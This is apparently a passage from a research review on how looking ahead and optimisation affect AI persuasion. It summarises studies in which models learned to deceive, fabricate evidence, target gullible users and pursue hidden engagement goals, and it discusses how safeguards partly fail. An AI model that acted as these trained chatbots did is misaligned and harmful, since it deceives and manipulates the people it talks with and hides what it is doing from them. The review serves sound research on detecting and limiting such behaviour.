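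Whether planning appears to help can depend on the simulated user. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several planning methods on GPT-5.5, with users played by a DeepSeek model that keeps an explicit record of its beliefs, desires and intentions. Without planning, GPT-5.5 obtained a promise to donate in 45 of 100 conversations. Six planning methods, including PPDPP and DialogXpert, obtained between 40 and 45. PPDPP had beaten plain GPT-3.5 in older tests, but it had no advantage over plain GPT-5.5 here. This doesn't prove that the earlier gains came from exploiting the simulated user, because GPT-5.5 may plan well enough by itself and none of the six methods uses tree search.

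Ma and colleagues also offer a quick way to check a simulator before relying on it. They stop a conversation, send messages of four increasing strengths to the simulated user, and see whether the reaction grows. For donations, their simulator's average reaction rose from 1.12 for the weakest message to 1.87 for the strongest, on a scale from 0 to 3. The reactions increased with message strength, as they should, but the weakest message already produced 60% of the strongest one's effect, so a search could still succeed with poor arguments against such a user.

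People have to come last in the sequence because they cost the most, and a held-out simulator can't replace them. Language models share many errors, as the eight models that misjudged Reddit arguments in similar ways showed, so a planner could exploit a weakness common to every model family. The recent studies mostly used people as readers:

| Study | Users in training | Users in the test | What people did |
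|---|---|---|---|
| TRIP | 40 personas | 300 personas of the same kinds | Evaluated the agents |
| Nozue and colleagues | None | GPT-4o, also the persuader | Compared and rated transcripts |
| MASP | A user that learns alongside the system | That user, its untrained version and a third simulator | Checked the automatic labels |
| Zhang, Gao and colleagues | Qwen3.5 | Six models | Rated dialogues |
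| Ma and colleagues | DeepSeek with a recorded state of mind | The same simulator | Compared transcripts blind |

People reading a transcript can notice that a simulated patient recovered too soon, but they can't tell from it whether they would have donated themselves. Testing that requires participants who have their own money to keep or give away and who are free to leave the conversation. It also requires about 390 people per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the donation rate from 50% to 60%, roughly ten times as many as talked to GDP-Zero.

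The planner should also record its estimate for every act it chooses, so that the researcher can compare predictions with outcomes. If it predicts an 80% success rate and people agree 50% of the time, it is overrating its acts by 30 percentage points. If this gap also appears with the held-out simulator, searching with a mixture of models may reduce it. If it appears only with people, the models share the error, and the designer needs data from real conversations.

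## How much does looking ahead add to an AI's power to persuade?

Researchers could measure what looking ahead adds by having the same language model talk to some people with tree search and to others without it, then comparing how much each group's beliefs or behaviour changed. A third group should talk to a version that writes several drafts and sends the best one without building a tree, to separate the benefit of looking ahead from the benefit of having more drafts. GDP-Zero's ablations did not include this version.

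There is little evidence on how much looking ahead adds to an AI's power to persuade. GDP-Zero's trial and the later test by Yang and colleagues compared a model with and without search, but both were too small to give a clear answer.

There is far more research on AI persuasion in general. In experiments since 2025, tens of thousands of people have argued with chatbots about politics, and thousands more have decided whether to give money away after talking to one. None of these chatbots simulated the other person's replies before choosing its own. The closest any came to search was in a set of experiments where some chatbots compared a dozen or more drafts at every turn.

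### Choosing the best of a dozen replies

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 76,977 UK adults talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy out of 100 before and after the conversation. The average effect was 9.4 points, measured as the difference in final rating between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

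Some of the chatbots used a reward model, a second model that scores drafts. The researchers made it by training GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from what had been said so far, how persuasive a conversation would be. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 drafts and sent the highest-scoring one.

This is a search one move deep. It resembles GDP-Zero's evaluator without the tree or the simulated user, but the reward model was trained on whether real people changed their opinions. The reward model can also give some credit for groundwork. If a certain kind of question often came before a large change of mind, the model could score it highly even though the question changes nothing by itself.

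Hackenburg and colleagues also tested other ways to make a chatbot more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Best of 12 drafts, with Llama models | 2.32 |
| Best of 12 or 20 drafts, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 | 0.63 |
| Training on the most persuasive past conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Tailoring replies to facts about the person | 0.43 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
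| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |

Choosing among drafts raised the smaller Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It helped the commercial models much less. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent drafts, so the reward model has less variation to choose from. GDP-Zero's ablations showed a similar difference between Codex and ChatGPT.

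The experiment may underestimate what a planner could do. All the drafts at each turn came from the same prompt, so the reward model chose between wordings of one strategy, whereas GDP-Zero chooses between different kinds of move. Hackenburg and colleagues expect larger gains from a reward model that chooses across strategies, but they didn't test one.

### Facts, true and false

Each chatbot in the 2025 experiments followed one of eight prompts. The simplest was only to be as persuasive as it could, and conversations with that prompt moved people by 8.34 points. The most persuasive prompt was to concentrate on facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.60 points. Deep canvassing, in which a canvasser asks about a person's experiences and listens before making a case, was less persuasive than the simplest prompt.

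That result casts some doubt on the idea that preparation helps persuade people, because deep canvassing spends its early turns on preparation. However, the chatbots used deep canvassing whether or not it suited the person, while a planner would use it only when it did well in its simulations.

Across the eight prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the amount of information explains much of what makes a chatbot persuasive. Information seems to explain less of the benefit of choosing among drafts. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation with the Llama models, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32-point benefit. The Llama models may gain more from each claim than this average suggests, but the reward model probably also selected for something besides the number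 of claims.

The more persuasive settings were usually less accurate. When GPT-4o was prompted to use facts and evidence, a fact-checking model rated 62% of its claims as accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. Choosing among drafts lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. The false claims themselves don't seem to persuade people, though. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make information up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive.

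Selecting for persuasiveness may also favour arguments that are hard to defend. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes 192 debates among 13 students and nine systems built on language models. Readers of short excerpts ranked all nine systems above every student. But under formal rules, where a debater loses by conceding the opponent's main claim or withdrawing their own, the systems ranked much lower.

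The gap was wider for systems in which one agent picked the most persuasive of several candidate sentences. Winning under the formal rules is a narrow kind of success, and a language model may lose just because it politely concedes too much. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about planners that evaluate a line only by whether it sounds convincing.

### Debaters and canvassers

If an AI's persuasive power came mainly from strategy, expert human persuaders should be hard to beat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18,978 conversations. The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were prompted to provide information but had no search and no reward model to choose among drafts.

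The AI's opponents included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters picked the policies, spent about eight hours on paid research and earned bonuses for doing well. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 fewer than the AI. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any moment in their old conversations. After coaching, these debaters moved opinions by 9.7 points, 4.1 fewer than the AI.

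The AI normally answered in under a second with an average of 294 words. When the researchers made it wait about 92 seconds and write about 55 words, as the coached debaters did, its advantage over them fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

So the AI had no detectable strategic advantage over these debaters once both had the same time and space. Both sides may have used strategy equally well, so this doesn't show that strategy was worthless. The experiment also changed the length and the delay together, so it can't show which one mattered. If the delay mattered, GDP-Zero's 35-second waits could have offset some of what it gained through better replies.

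The last of the four experiments used real money and the same charity as PersuasionForGood. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional fundraisers, or to an AI about something unrelated. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers, whose firm had collected for the charity for seven years, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the unrelated chat. Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

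Claude had a single instruction for everyone, to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. One good instruction can therefore change behaviour substantially without any search. The amounts were small, and a new donation offer about four and a half months later showed no lasting effect.

An experiment the size of the comparison between the fast and slowed AI, where the 95% interval ran from 2.8 to 5.5 points, would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true benefit of two points from search. If search adds only 0.6 points, as choosing among drafts did for the commercial models, the experiment would need roughly nine times as many conversations for the same chance of detecting it.

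### Persuasion that requires planning

In most conversations, it is hard to tell whether a persuader planned ahead or just made good points. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* describes a game that distinguishes the two. "Planning theory of mind" is the ability to work out what someone knows and wants, and use that to plan how to change their mind. The AI persuader was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Such models work through a problem before they answer, so o3 could in principle plan several turns ahead without a separate search program.

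In the game, the target chooses one of three proposals. In a round about AI policy, for example, each proposal affects the safety of language models, the speed of development and public trust, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose proposal A. The target doesn't know four of the facts and starts out preferring C. If it learned all four, it would choose B. It chooses A only if it learns two particular facts and doesn't learn the other two.

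The persuader must therefore find out what the target knows and cares about, then reveal the two useful facts and withhold the harmful ones. The "revealed" version shows the target's knowledge and values on the persuader's screen, while the "hidden" version requires the persuader to ask about them. These questions don't persuade the target by themselves, so a persuader that judges its next message only by its immediate effect has no reason to ask them.

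Revealing facts at random rarely works. If a persuader reveals $n$ facts at random, possibly repeating some, the chance of success is

$$P = \left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^n\left[1 - 2\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^n + \left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^n\right]$$

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance that both useful facts then come up. The combined chance is highest with six facts, at 7.5%.

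The researchers used three kinds of target. The first was a "rational" bot that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing, and changed its choice only when new facts justified it. The second was a person who played a role with assigned values, and the third was a person who acted on their own. The table shows how often the target ended up choosing the persuader's proposal:

| Target | Version | o3 | Human persuaders |
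|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Rational bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

Against the bot in the hidden version, o3 did no better than chance. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders (4.7 per game versus 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 versus 2.5). When it was shown the hidden information, it succeeded three times as often as the humans did. It could work out which facts to reveal, but it didn't first gather the information it needed.

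That weakness hardly mattered when the targets were people. In the hidden version, o3 did at least as well as the human persuaders, although it asked less than one question per game. People often volunteered what they wanted. They also responded to things the bot ignored, such as an argument that they should care about something else. The researchers worked out what the bot would have chosen if it had heard the same facts as the people with assigned values. In the hidden version, o3 persuaded those people in 51% of games but would have persuaded the bot in only 2%.

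The researchers conclude that a model can persuade people well without this kind of planning, and that success at persuasion is therefore poor evidence that a model understands minds as people do. They add that o3 may have failed for other reasons, such as keeping poor track of what it had learned or expecting a more cooperative partner.

The table also offers some evidence for planning. When people acted on their own values, o3 succeeded 43% of the time without knowing those values and 94% of the time when it could see the person's survey answers about them. A planner that asked the right questions first might close part of that gap. But the comparison covers only 41 games, because the researchers excluded most of the games in that experiment, and the difference is no longer significant when they relax the exclusions.

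Knowing the person helps much less in political persuasion, where tailoring added only 0.43 points in the 2025 experiments. This may be because the target's values determine which facts will backfire in the game, whereas the same evidence may work on most people in a political argument.

It's unclear whether tree search would have helped o3 against the bot. GDP-Zero's open-loop search tends to undervalue questions because it can't plan different moves for different answers. Jang and colleagues' negotiation planner, which infers the other side's hidden goals, would suit the game better. o3 is also an old model by late-2026 standards, and newer models may ask better questions.

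### Waiting for an opening

Timing should matter most when the persuader can't choose the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants got a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was supposed to raise the subject only when it fitted naturally, for example in a chat about jobs. A second model removed some of the mentions that seemed forced.

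The chatbot worked from a prompt, without search or training in persuasion. After eight weeks, it had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved opinions by 0.36. Expressed as votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, the first effect is about 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so it could be zero. The second is about 21 points.

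The chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants never encountered it, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics about the economy. When basic income came up, the sentences mentioning it totalled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

A planner that looked ahead might create more openings for persuasion by gradually steering a chat about household bills, for example, towards the topic. But more openings alone probably wouldn't help much. Velez and colleagues used each person's earlier chats to predict how many openings they would provide. The top third had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but the effect on their opinions was no larger. Steering could also be easy to notice. Users found even this restrained chatbot slightly more biased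 and were less willing to recommend it.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which one product in five was sponsored. When a chatbot tried to persuade participants, 61.2% chose a sponsored product, compared with 26.8% when the chatbot only displayed the products. A "Sponsored" label and a warning lowered the 61.2% only to 55.5%. The comparison is between trying to persuade and not trying, so it doesn't show whether looking ahead would add anything.

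Fewer studies have examined when people change their minds during a conversation. In a study by Moore and colleagues, people argued with GPT-5, and those whose opinions changed substantially had moved by an average of about 44 points out of 100 by the end, with most of the movement coming early. If people who can be persuaded usually change their minds within a message or two, a planner has little time to prepare them for later arguments. However, GPT-5 argued its case from the start, so opinions may have shifted early only because the arguments came early.

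### When does the order of moves matter?

Looking ahead can improve a conversation only if one move changes the effect of another. Suppose one argument moves a person by 3 points and a second by 2, whatever else the chatbot says. The order makes no difference, and a chatbot that always picks the strongest remaining argument moves the person by the full 5 points. Now suppose a question has no effect by itself but doubles the effect of the first argument, because the chatbot can tailor the argument to the person's answer. If the chatbot can send only two messages, asking the question and then making the first argument moves the person by 6 points, while making both arguments moves them by 5.

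Looking ahead probably adds less when persuading people about politics than when bargaining or fundraising. In the experiments on political opinions, persuasion rises with the number of claims, and nothing in the results depends on their order. Order seems to matter more in bargaining and fundraising, because a buyer can't easily take back a high offer, and someone who has just refused to donate may not want to hear another request. The large human studies have concentrated on opinions, so they may underestimate what planning would add in a negotiation.

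A persuader may also need to adapt when someone resists. *DiPS*, the system for persuading residents to evacuate, treats a resident's state of mind as changeable and only partly observable, and chooses again among several persuasion policies at each turn. Someone who doubts that a fire is close needs different help from someone who won't leave a pet behind, and the chatbot may discover the second problem only after solving the first. But a model that responds well to the latest message may handle this too, because adapting to a new objection requires looking ahead only if the best reply depends on what will happen later.

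Strong models may already do much of this without a separate planner. o3's failure against the rational bot is evidence that a reasoning model doesn't always plan when it needs to. In the donation test by Ma and colleagues, though, explicit planning gave GPT-5.5 no advantage with simulated users. It added little on their other two tasks either, where scores run from 0 to 1:

| Task | Plain GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with six planning methods |
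|---|---|---|
| Price negotiation | 0.484 | 0.433 to 0.489 |
| Emotional support | 0.601 | 0.473 to 0.632 |

Even negotiation, where foresight should help most, shows almost no gain, though a tree search might still do better.

### Looking ahead during training

Ma and colleagues also used branching simulations to train a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, which then replies without search. At selected points in a practice conversation, their method tries two strategies, each worded two ways, and continues every version to the end. The simulated user starts each version from the same saved state of mind, so the results are directly comparable.

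The training separates the value of the strategy from that of the wording:

$$Q - V = (U - V) + (Q - U)$$

$V$ is the expected final score before the model chooses anything, $U$ is the expected score after it chooses a strategy, and $Q$ is the expected score once it has also chosen the words. Suppose that $V$ is 0.40, choosing to ask about past giving gives a $U$ of 0.46, and wording the question clumsily gives a $Q$ of 0.43. Training credits the strategy with 0.06 and penalizes the wording by 0.03. Training on only the total gain of 0.03 would reward the clumsy wording as well.

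On the donation task, the plain model scored 0.39. Imitating good conversations raised this to 0.42, and the branching practice raised it to 0.46, about the same as plain GPT-5.5. In negotiation, the same three models scored 0.353, 0.440 and 0.491. When Ma and colleagues replaced the separate values with a single shared one, the model scored lower than the imitating model on all three tasks.

With 100 test conversations per task, the four-point gain in donations could easily be due to chance. The model was also trained and tested with the same kind of simulated user. Five annotators who read the fundraising transcripts found the trained model more persuasive than plain GPT-5.5 but less natural.

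Other researchers have also applied reinforcement learning to whole conversations. *ATPO* (2026) uses a tree to train models for medical dialogue, and treats variation in the estimated long-term values at a turn as a sign of uncertainty about what will follow. Zeng et al. (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, train a persuader over ten turns using a running estimate of the other person's personality. Their reward includes a penalty when that person changes their mind, which discourages the persuader from winning promises that won't last.

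That penalty covers only the conversation, but people's opinions keep changing afterwards. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants from their 2026 opinion experiments after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A planner that scores only the final turn can give the same score to a change of mind that lasts and one that fades within weeks.

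## When does planned persuasion become manipulation, and what limits it?

A planner tests possible messages on a simulated listener and sends the one that scores best. People do something similar when they rehearse asking for a pay rise, and good teachers plan explanations around the mistakes students are likely to make. Simulating the other person therefore doesn't by itself make persuasion manipulative. That depends on how the chosen message influences the listener and what the speaker hides.

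*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if these withstand the person's scrutiny. The paper considers an attempt to manipulate someone harmful even if it fails (process harm). A successful attempt may also lead the person to act against their own interests (outcome harm).

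### Three accounts of manipulation

Many philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses reason. A donor uses her judgement if she gives because she has learned what the charity does, but not if she would give to anybody who repeated the same sentence four times. Moore and colleagues found that some simulated users do give in to such repetition. The philosophers' account has trouble with emotion, because a description of a hungry child stirs pity but also states a fact that bears on whether to give. It also seems to miss ordinary lies, since a donor can reason carefully from a false figure.

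The philosopher Robert Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery that tries to put someone into a "faulty mental state", such as a false belief, an emotion out of proportion to its cause, or attention fixed on the wrong thing. Lies count, and so does feigning interest in worthless items, as Lewis and colleagues' negotiators did. True statements can count too. In the game that tested o3's persuasion, the persuader won by revealing two true facts and withholding two others that would have changed the target's choice.

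Noggle's manipulator has some idea of what the other person ought to believe and leads them away from it. This account doesn't easily fit a planner, which has no such idea and only estimates which line will score best. The philosopher Michael Klenk avoids this problem by describing manipulation as careless influence, in which the manipulator picks an effective method without caring whether it shows the other person any reasons. That description fits a planner well, but it may be too broad, because even a true and relevant appeal would count as manipulative if the search chose it only because it worked. One reply is that any carelessness belongs to the designer, who can add other checks.

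Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum emphasise secrecy, defining manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of software that exposes manipulative tactics to users, likewise defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective hidden from them.

The people in GDP-Zero's trial knew that they were talking to a chatbot, and its aim became obvious once it asked for money. They couldn't see the 21 or so simulated lines that it didn't send, but human fundraisers don't share their discarded pitches either. A more useful test is whether a line would still work if the listener knew why the speaker had chosen it. "Save the Children works in over 100 countries" passes easily, but an appeal that the planner selected because the person seemed lonely probably doesn't. Planners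 that build a profile of each user, as UDP does, are therefore more worrying than those that simulate a generic donor.

### Nothing in the score rules it out

Yu et al. describe GDP-Zero as "fundamentally goal-agnostic" and warn that someone could use it for scams. He et al. give the same warning about DPDP. The search works the same way whether its prompts describe a charity or a fraud.

Manipulation could also arise when the cause is good and the operator is honest. The search scores each line by how the simulated user reacts, and a donation gets the full score whether the donor heard a good reason or just wanted the conversation to end. Suppose an accurate description of the charity's work has an average score of 0.30, and a hint that only selfish people refuse has an average of 0.35. The planner will send the hint, and running more simulations will make it choose the hint more reliably.

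Selecting among drafts can also make a rare fault common. Suppose 5% of a model's drafts contain an invented figure, and the simulated donor always prefers those drafts. A chatbot that sends its first draft will send an invented figure 5% of the time. If it sends the best of three drafts, the rate rises to 14%, and with the best of twelve it reaches 46%. The effect may be much smaller in practice. Accuracy fell only slightly when Hackenburg and colleagues chose among drafts from Llama models.

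The score doesn't prevent manipulation, but that doesn't mean the search will produce it. If accurate facts persuade the simulated user most, the search will choose accurate facts. How often it chooses manipulation depends on how often pressure or deception scores higher than the best honest approach.

SCOPE is a harder case because its objective may conflict with the user's. Its reward was the length of the user's messages, which Chen and colleagues justify partly on commercial grounds, since many providers charge by the token. SCOPE drew about 150 more tokens from its simulated users over five turns. But people also write more when a chatbot has misunderstood or annoyed them, and the reward counts those messages in the same way. Someone who wants a quick answer also gains nothing from a longer chat.

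The user presumably thinks the chatbot chose its reply because it was the best answer. On Susser's account, SCOPE's hidden objective of keeping the user talking is a stronger reason to call it manipulative than anything in GDP-Zero's charity appeals. The individual replies may be harmless, and few people would mind learning that a chatbot opened with "That's a tough one!" to keep them talking. The concern grows if the same objective guides thousands of conversations with someone who finds it hard to stop.

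The same planning method can also protect users. When Chen and colleagues rewarded SCOPE for avoiding harmful content instead, it did better than planners that looked only one turn ahead. A developer could combine the two rewards, but the conflict of interest would remain, because the harm score comes from Llama Guard 2, which detects unsafe content and isn't meant to flag a friendly remark that prolongs a chat.

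### Why people found GDP-Zero less manipulative

Yu and colleagues ran the only direct test of whether tree search makes a chatbot seem manipulative, and the chatbot with search scored lowest. People rated how manipulative their chatbot was from 1 to 5. GDP-Zero, which uses tree search, averaged 2.29, compared with 2.64 for the rule-based system RAP and 2.96 for ChatGPT without search.

The paper marks GDP-Zero's result as significant at p < 0.01. A two-sided t-test on the published averages gives weaker support for the difference from ChatGPT, with p ≈ 0.04 and a 95% interval from 0.04 to 1.30 points. The difference from RAP could easily be due to chance. Still, the results show no sign that search made the chatbot feel more manipulative, and some evidence that it made the chatbot feel less so.

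Timing may explain it, since GDP-Zero asked for money later than plain ChatGPT did, and Yu and colleagues point to conversations in which ChatGPT and RAP asked at an awkward moment. A chatbot feels pushy when it asks for money before it has answered any questions. A planner can learn to avoid this just because pushiness doesn't work.

Listeners can only report influence they notice. Someone who believed GDP-Zero's unsupported claim that $5 buys malaria medicine for a child would probably have found the chatbot informative. If manipulation works by deception or by staying hidden, the most successful cases should get the lowest manipulation ratings. Optimising for a listener's reactions also rewards avoiding anything that feels manipulative, whether or not it is. Researchers could learn more by showing participants the false claims and rejected drafts afterwards and asking whether they still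 stand by their decision.

The list of permitted acts may also have helped. GDP-Zero uses only four of the ten persuasive strategies labelled in PersuasionForGood. The six it leaves out include "foot-in-the-door", in which the persuader starts with a small request to make a larger one easier to accept. They also include two that a chatbot could use only by lying, which are personal stories and "self-modeling", in which persuaders say that they themselves donate.

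The list of seven permitted acts can't explain why GDP-Zero got a lower rating than plain ChatGPT, because both chose from it, though it may have lowered both ratings. It also doesn't reliably keep out the excluded strategies. In the sample conversation that ChatGPT receives as a model, the line labelled as an emotion appeal includes "I usually donate". In another example from the paper, the chatbot calls Save the Children a cause it is "passionate about". Each time, the planner chose a permitted act, but the text written for that act contained a false personal claim.

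### What models learn from people's reactions

There is more evidence on training than on search. Both select for whatever produces the desired reaction, but training changes the model, usually over thousands of conversations.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when told about it. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

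In another task, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as a temptation to use drugs. At first, every user rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the urge, and it learned to do so. The researchers then changed the simulation so that only 2% of users rewarded this, and the descriptions of those users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage those users' urges and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

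Training can find such a small group because treating it differently raises the average reward. Suppose that encouragement earns 1 point from the 2% and nothing from the others, while sound advice earns 1 point from the others and nothing from the 2%. Always giving sound advice earns an average of 0.98, and always encouraging earns 0.02. Telling the groups apart and giving each the response it rewards earns 1.00. The developer would see average satisfaction rise by only 0.02, and most users would have no complaint.

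Williams and colleagues wrote the users' reactions into the simulation and ran no tests with real users, so these results don't show how many real people would reward bad advice. But the result for the 2% means that the reactions need to be realistic only for a small minority of users. The conversations were only one or two turns long, so a model doesn't need to look far ahead to learn manipulation. It's unclear how much looking further ahead would add, because in exploratory tests with up to ten turns, training was unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much more.

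El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, put models in competition. Two open models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts, and 20 simulated readers picked the version they preferred. The models then learned from the winning texts. In one method, they also learned to predict the readers' comments, with these results:

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained version | False content before | After |
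|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

False content rose in five of the six cases, even though the prompts included instructions to remain truthful. One of the trained model's sales pitches described a watch case as silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description. The large rise for Qwen on social media is hard to dismiss, but Llama became more accurate on the same task, so competition doesn't always increase false content.

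The paper's abstract makes the sales result look worse than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3-point sales gain raised deception by 5.7%. The other method's 14.0% rise amounts to about three or four extra deceptive pitches across 1,024 test products, with one pitch for each.

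El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the trained Llama model and one from the original. People chose the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, so training on simulated customers produced text that people preferred. The share of pitches with detected falsehoods rose by only 0.3 percentage points, which is far too little to explain a result six points above an even split, even if every additional false pitch won a customer. In sales, deception seems to be a by-product of the training rather than the main reason it worked.

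### Prosecutors who invent evidence

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, come closest to the reward that a dialogue planner uses. Their model played a prosecutor in historical cases from London's Old Bailey court, with a fixed list of evidence for each case. It had three turns to convince a simulated juror, and apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was the change in the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted:

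$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0$$

The evidence list was fixed, so a judge model could flag any claim of evidence that wasn't on it as a fabrication. The researchers trained on 1,121 cases and tested on 100 others. With a stubborn juror, whose belief began at 0.1, training raised the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of the two main models. Fabrications rose from about one per case to more than six. The model also became more coercive, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". Fabrication also increased in selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which the model hadn't been trained on.

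Honest methods could also succeed. Wei and colleagues measured how the use of each of 42 strategies related to the juror's final belief across 8,800 conversations, controlling for differences between cases, models and prompts. Misrepresentation, coercion and false information were among the strategies most strongly linked to a higher final belief, but logical appeals were also positively linked to it. The training reward did not favor honest strategies over dishonest ones.

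After training, the model used false information in 73% of cases with a neutral juror and in nearly all cases with a stubborn one. This is a risk for developers who train against reluctant simulated users to avoid easy successes. If the simulated user is stubborn but can't tell good evidence from bad, the planner may learn to invent more convincing evidence.

The model wasn't always lying in the ordinary sense, because it couldn't always recognise its own fabrications. When the researchers showed it some of them alongside the evidence list and asked whether they were true, it often said they were, especially when it had to answer as prosecutor. Training made it worse at recognising fabrications, even as they became more obvious. Klenk's idea of careless influence covers a speaker that can't recognise its own falsehoods, but Noggle's account of trickery may not.

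Optimisation doesn't always make models more deceptive, and models can deceive without it. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a short run of reinforcement learning produced no clear change in how often a model lied, and training it on honest examples reduced its lying. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), AI traders ran competing businesses without being instructed to deceive. A classifier judged 12.6% of their 2,583 emails to be misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims. More capable models were neither more nor less likely to send such emails.

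If ordinary drafts already contain such claims, a planner can select them. But a search with ten simulations per turn optimizes much less strongly than 100 steps of training, and it can send only messages that the underlying model would generate. No study has yet counted false claims or pressure tactics from the same chatbot with and without tree search, although the experiment would be inexpensive.

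### Safeguards and what gets past them

Limiting the planner to approved acts is the simplest safeguard, and it adds no computation at run time. It works best against tactics that need their own act, such as threats or false deadlines. It can't control wording, as the chatbot's supposed passion for charity shows, and "emotion appeal" covers both an honest account of a child's situation and an attempt to shame the listener. It also doesn't stop the planner from repeating a permitted act until the person gives in. To prevent that, a designer can add rules about sequences, such as letting the chatbot ask once more after a refusal before it must drop the subject.

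Penalising false claims works on the wording. If $v$ is the score for a line, the planner could use

$$v' = v - \lambda f$$

where $f$ is 1 if a fact-checker flags the line and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. Suppose an invented figure raises the score by 0.20 and the checker catches half of such figures. The average penalty is then $0.5\lambda$, so $\lambda$ has to be greater than 0.40 to make inventing figures a losing strategy. But no penalty is large enough for a type of falsehood that the checker always misses, and a search will favour whatever gets through.

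When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot in the booking task stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but learned to talk users out of booking. This is harder to catch because "are you sure?" is often a reasonable question. In the therapy task, adding ordinary safety training improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

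Wei and colleagues balanced persuasion and honesty better by combining three methods than by using any one alone. They gave the model guidance on acceptable strategies, trained it on a small number of honest examples, and subtracted reward for misaligned tactics. Teaching the model to detect fabrications didn't reliably make it more honest, so a planner needs an incentive to avoid false claims as well as the ability to detect them. A charity has an advantage here because it can supply a list of approved facts, like the evidence list in the court cases, and reject any figure that isn't on it.

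Even a perfect fact-checker would pass true statements that mislead, or that the planner repeats to wear someone down. One response is to change the simulated user so that the planner gains nothing by pressuring it. Liu and colleagues took a step in this direction with MASP, whose stricter success measure counts only donors who behaved rationally.

The judge checks whether the donor's reply is rational, not whether the chatbot's claims are true. A donor who hears that $5 will save a child's life has good reason to give it, so an invented figure can pass this test as easily as a real one. A simulated user who yields only to good reasons therefore needs to be paired with a fact-checker. If the planner practises only with rational users, we also don't learn how its messages affect people who are grieving or confused.

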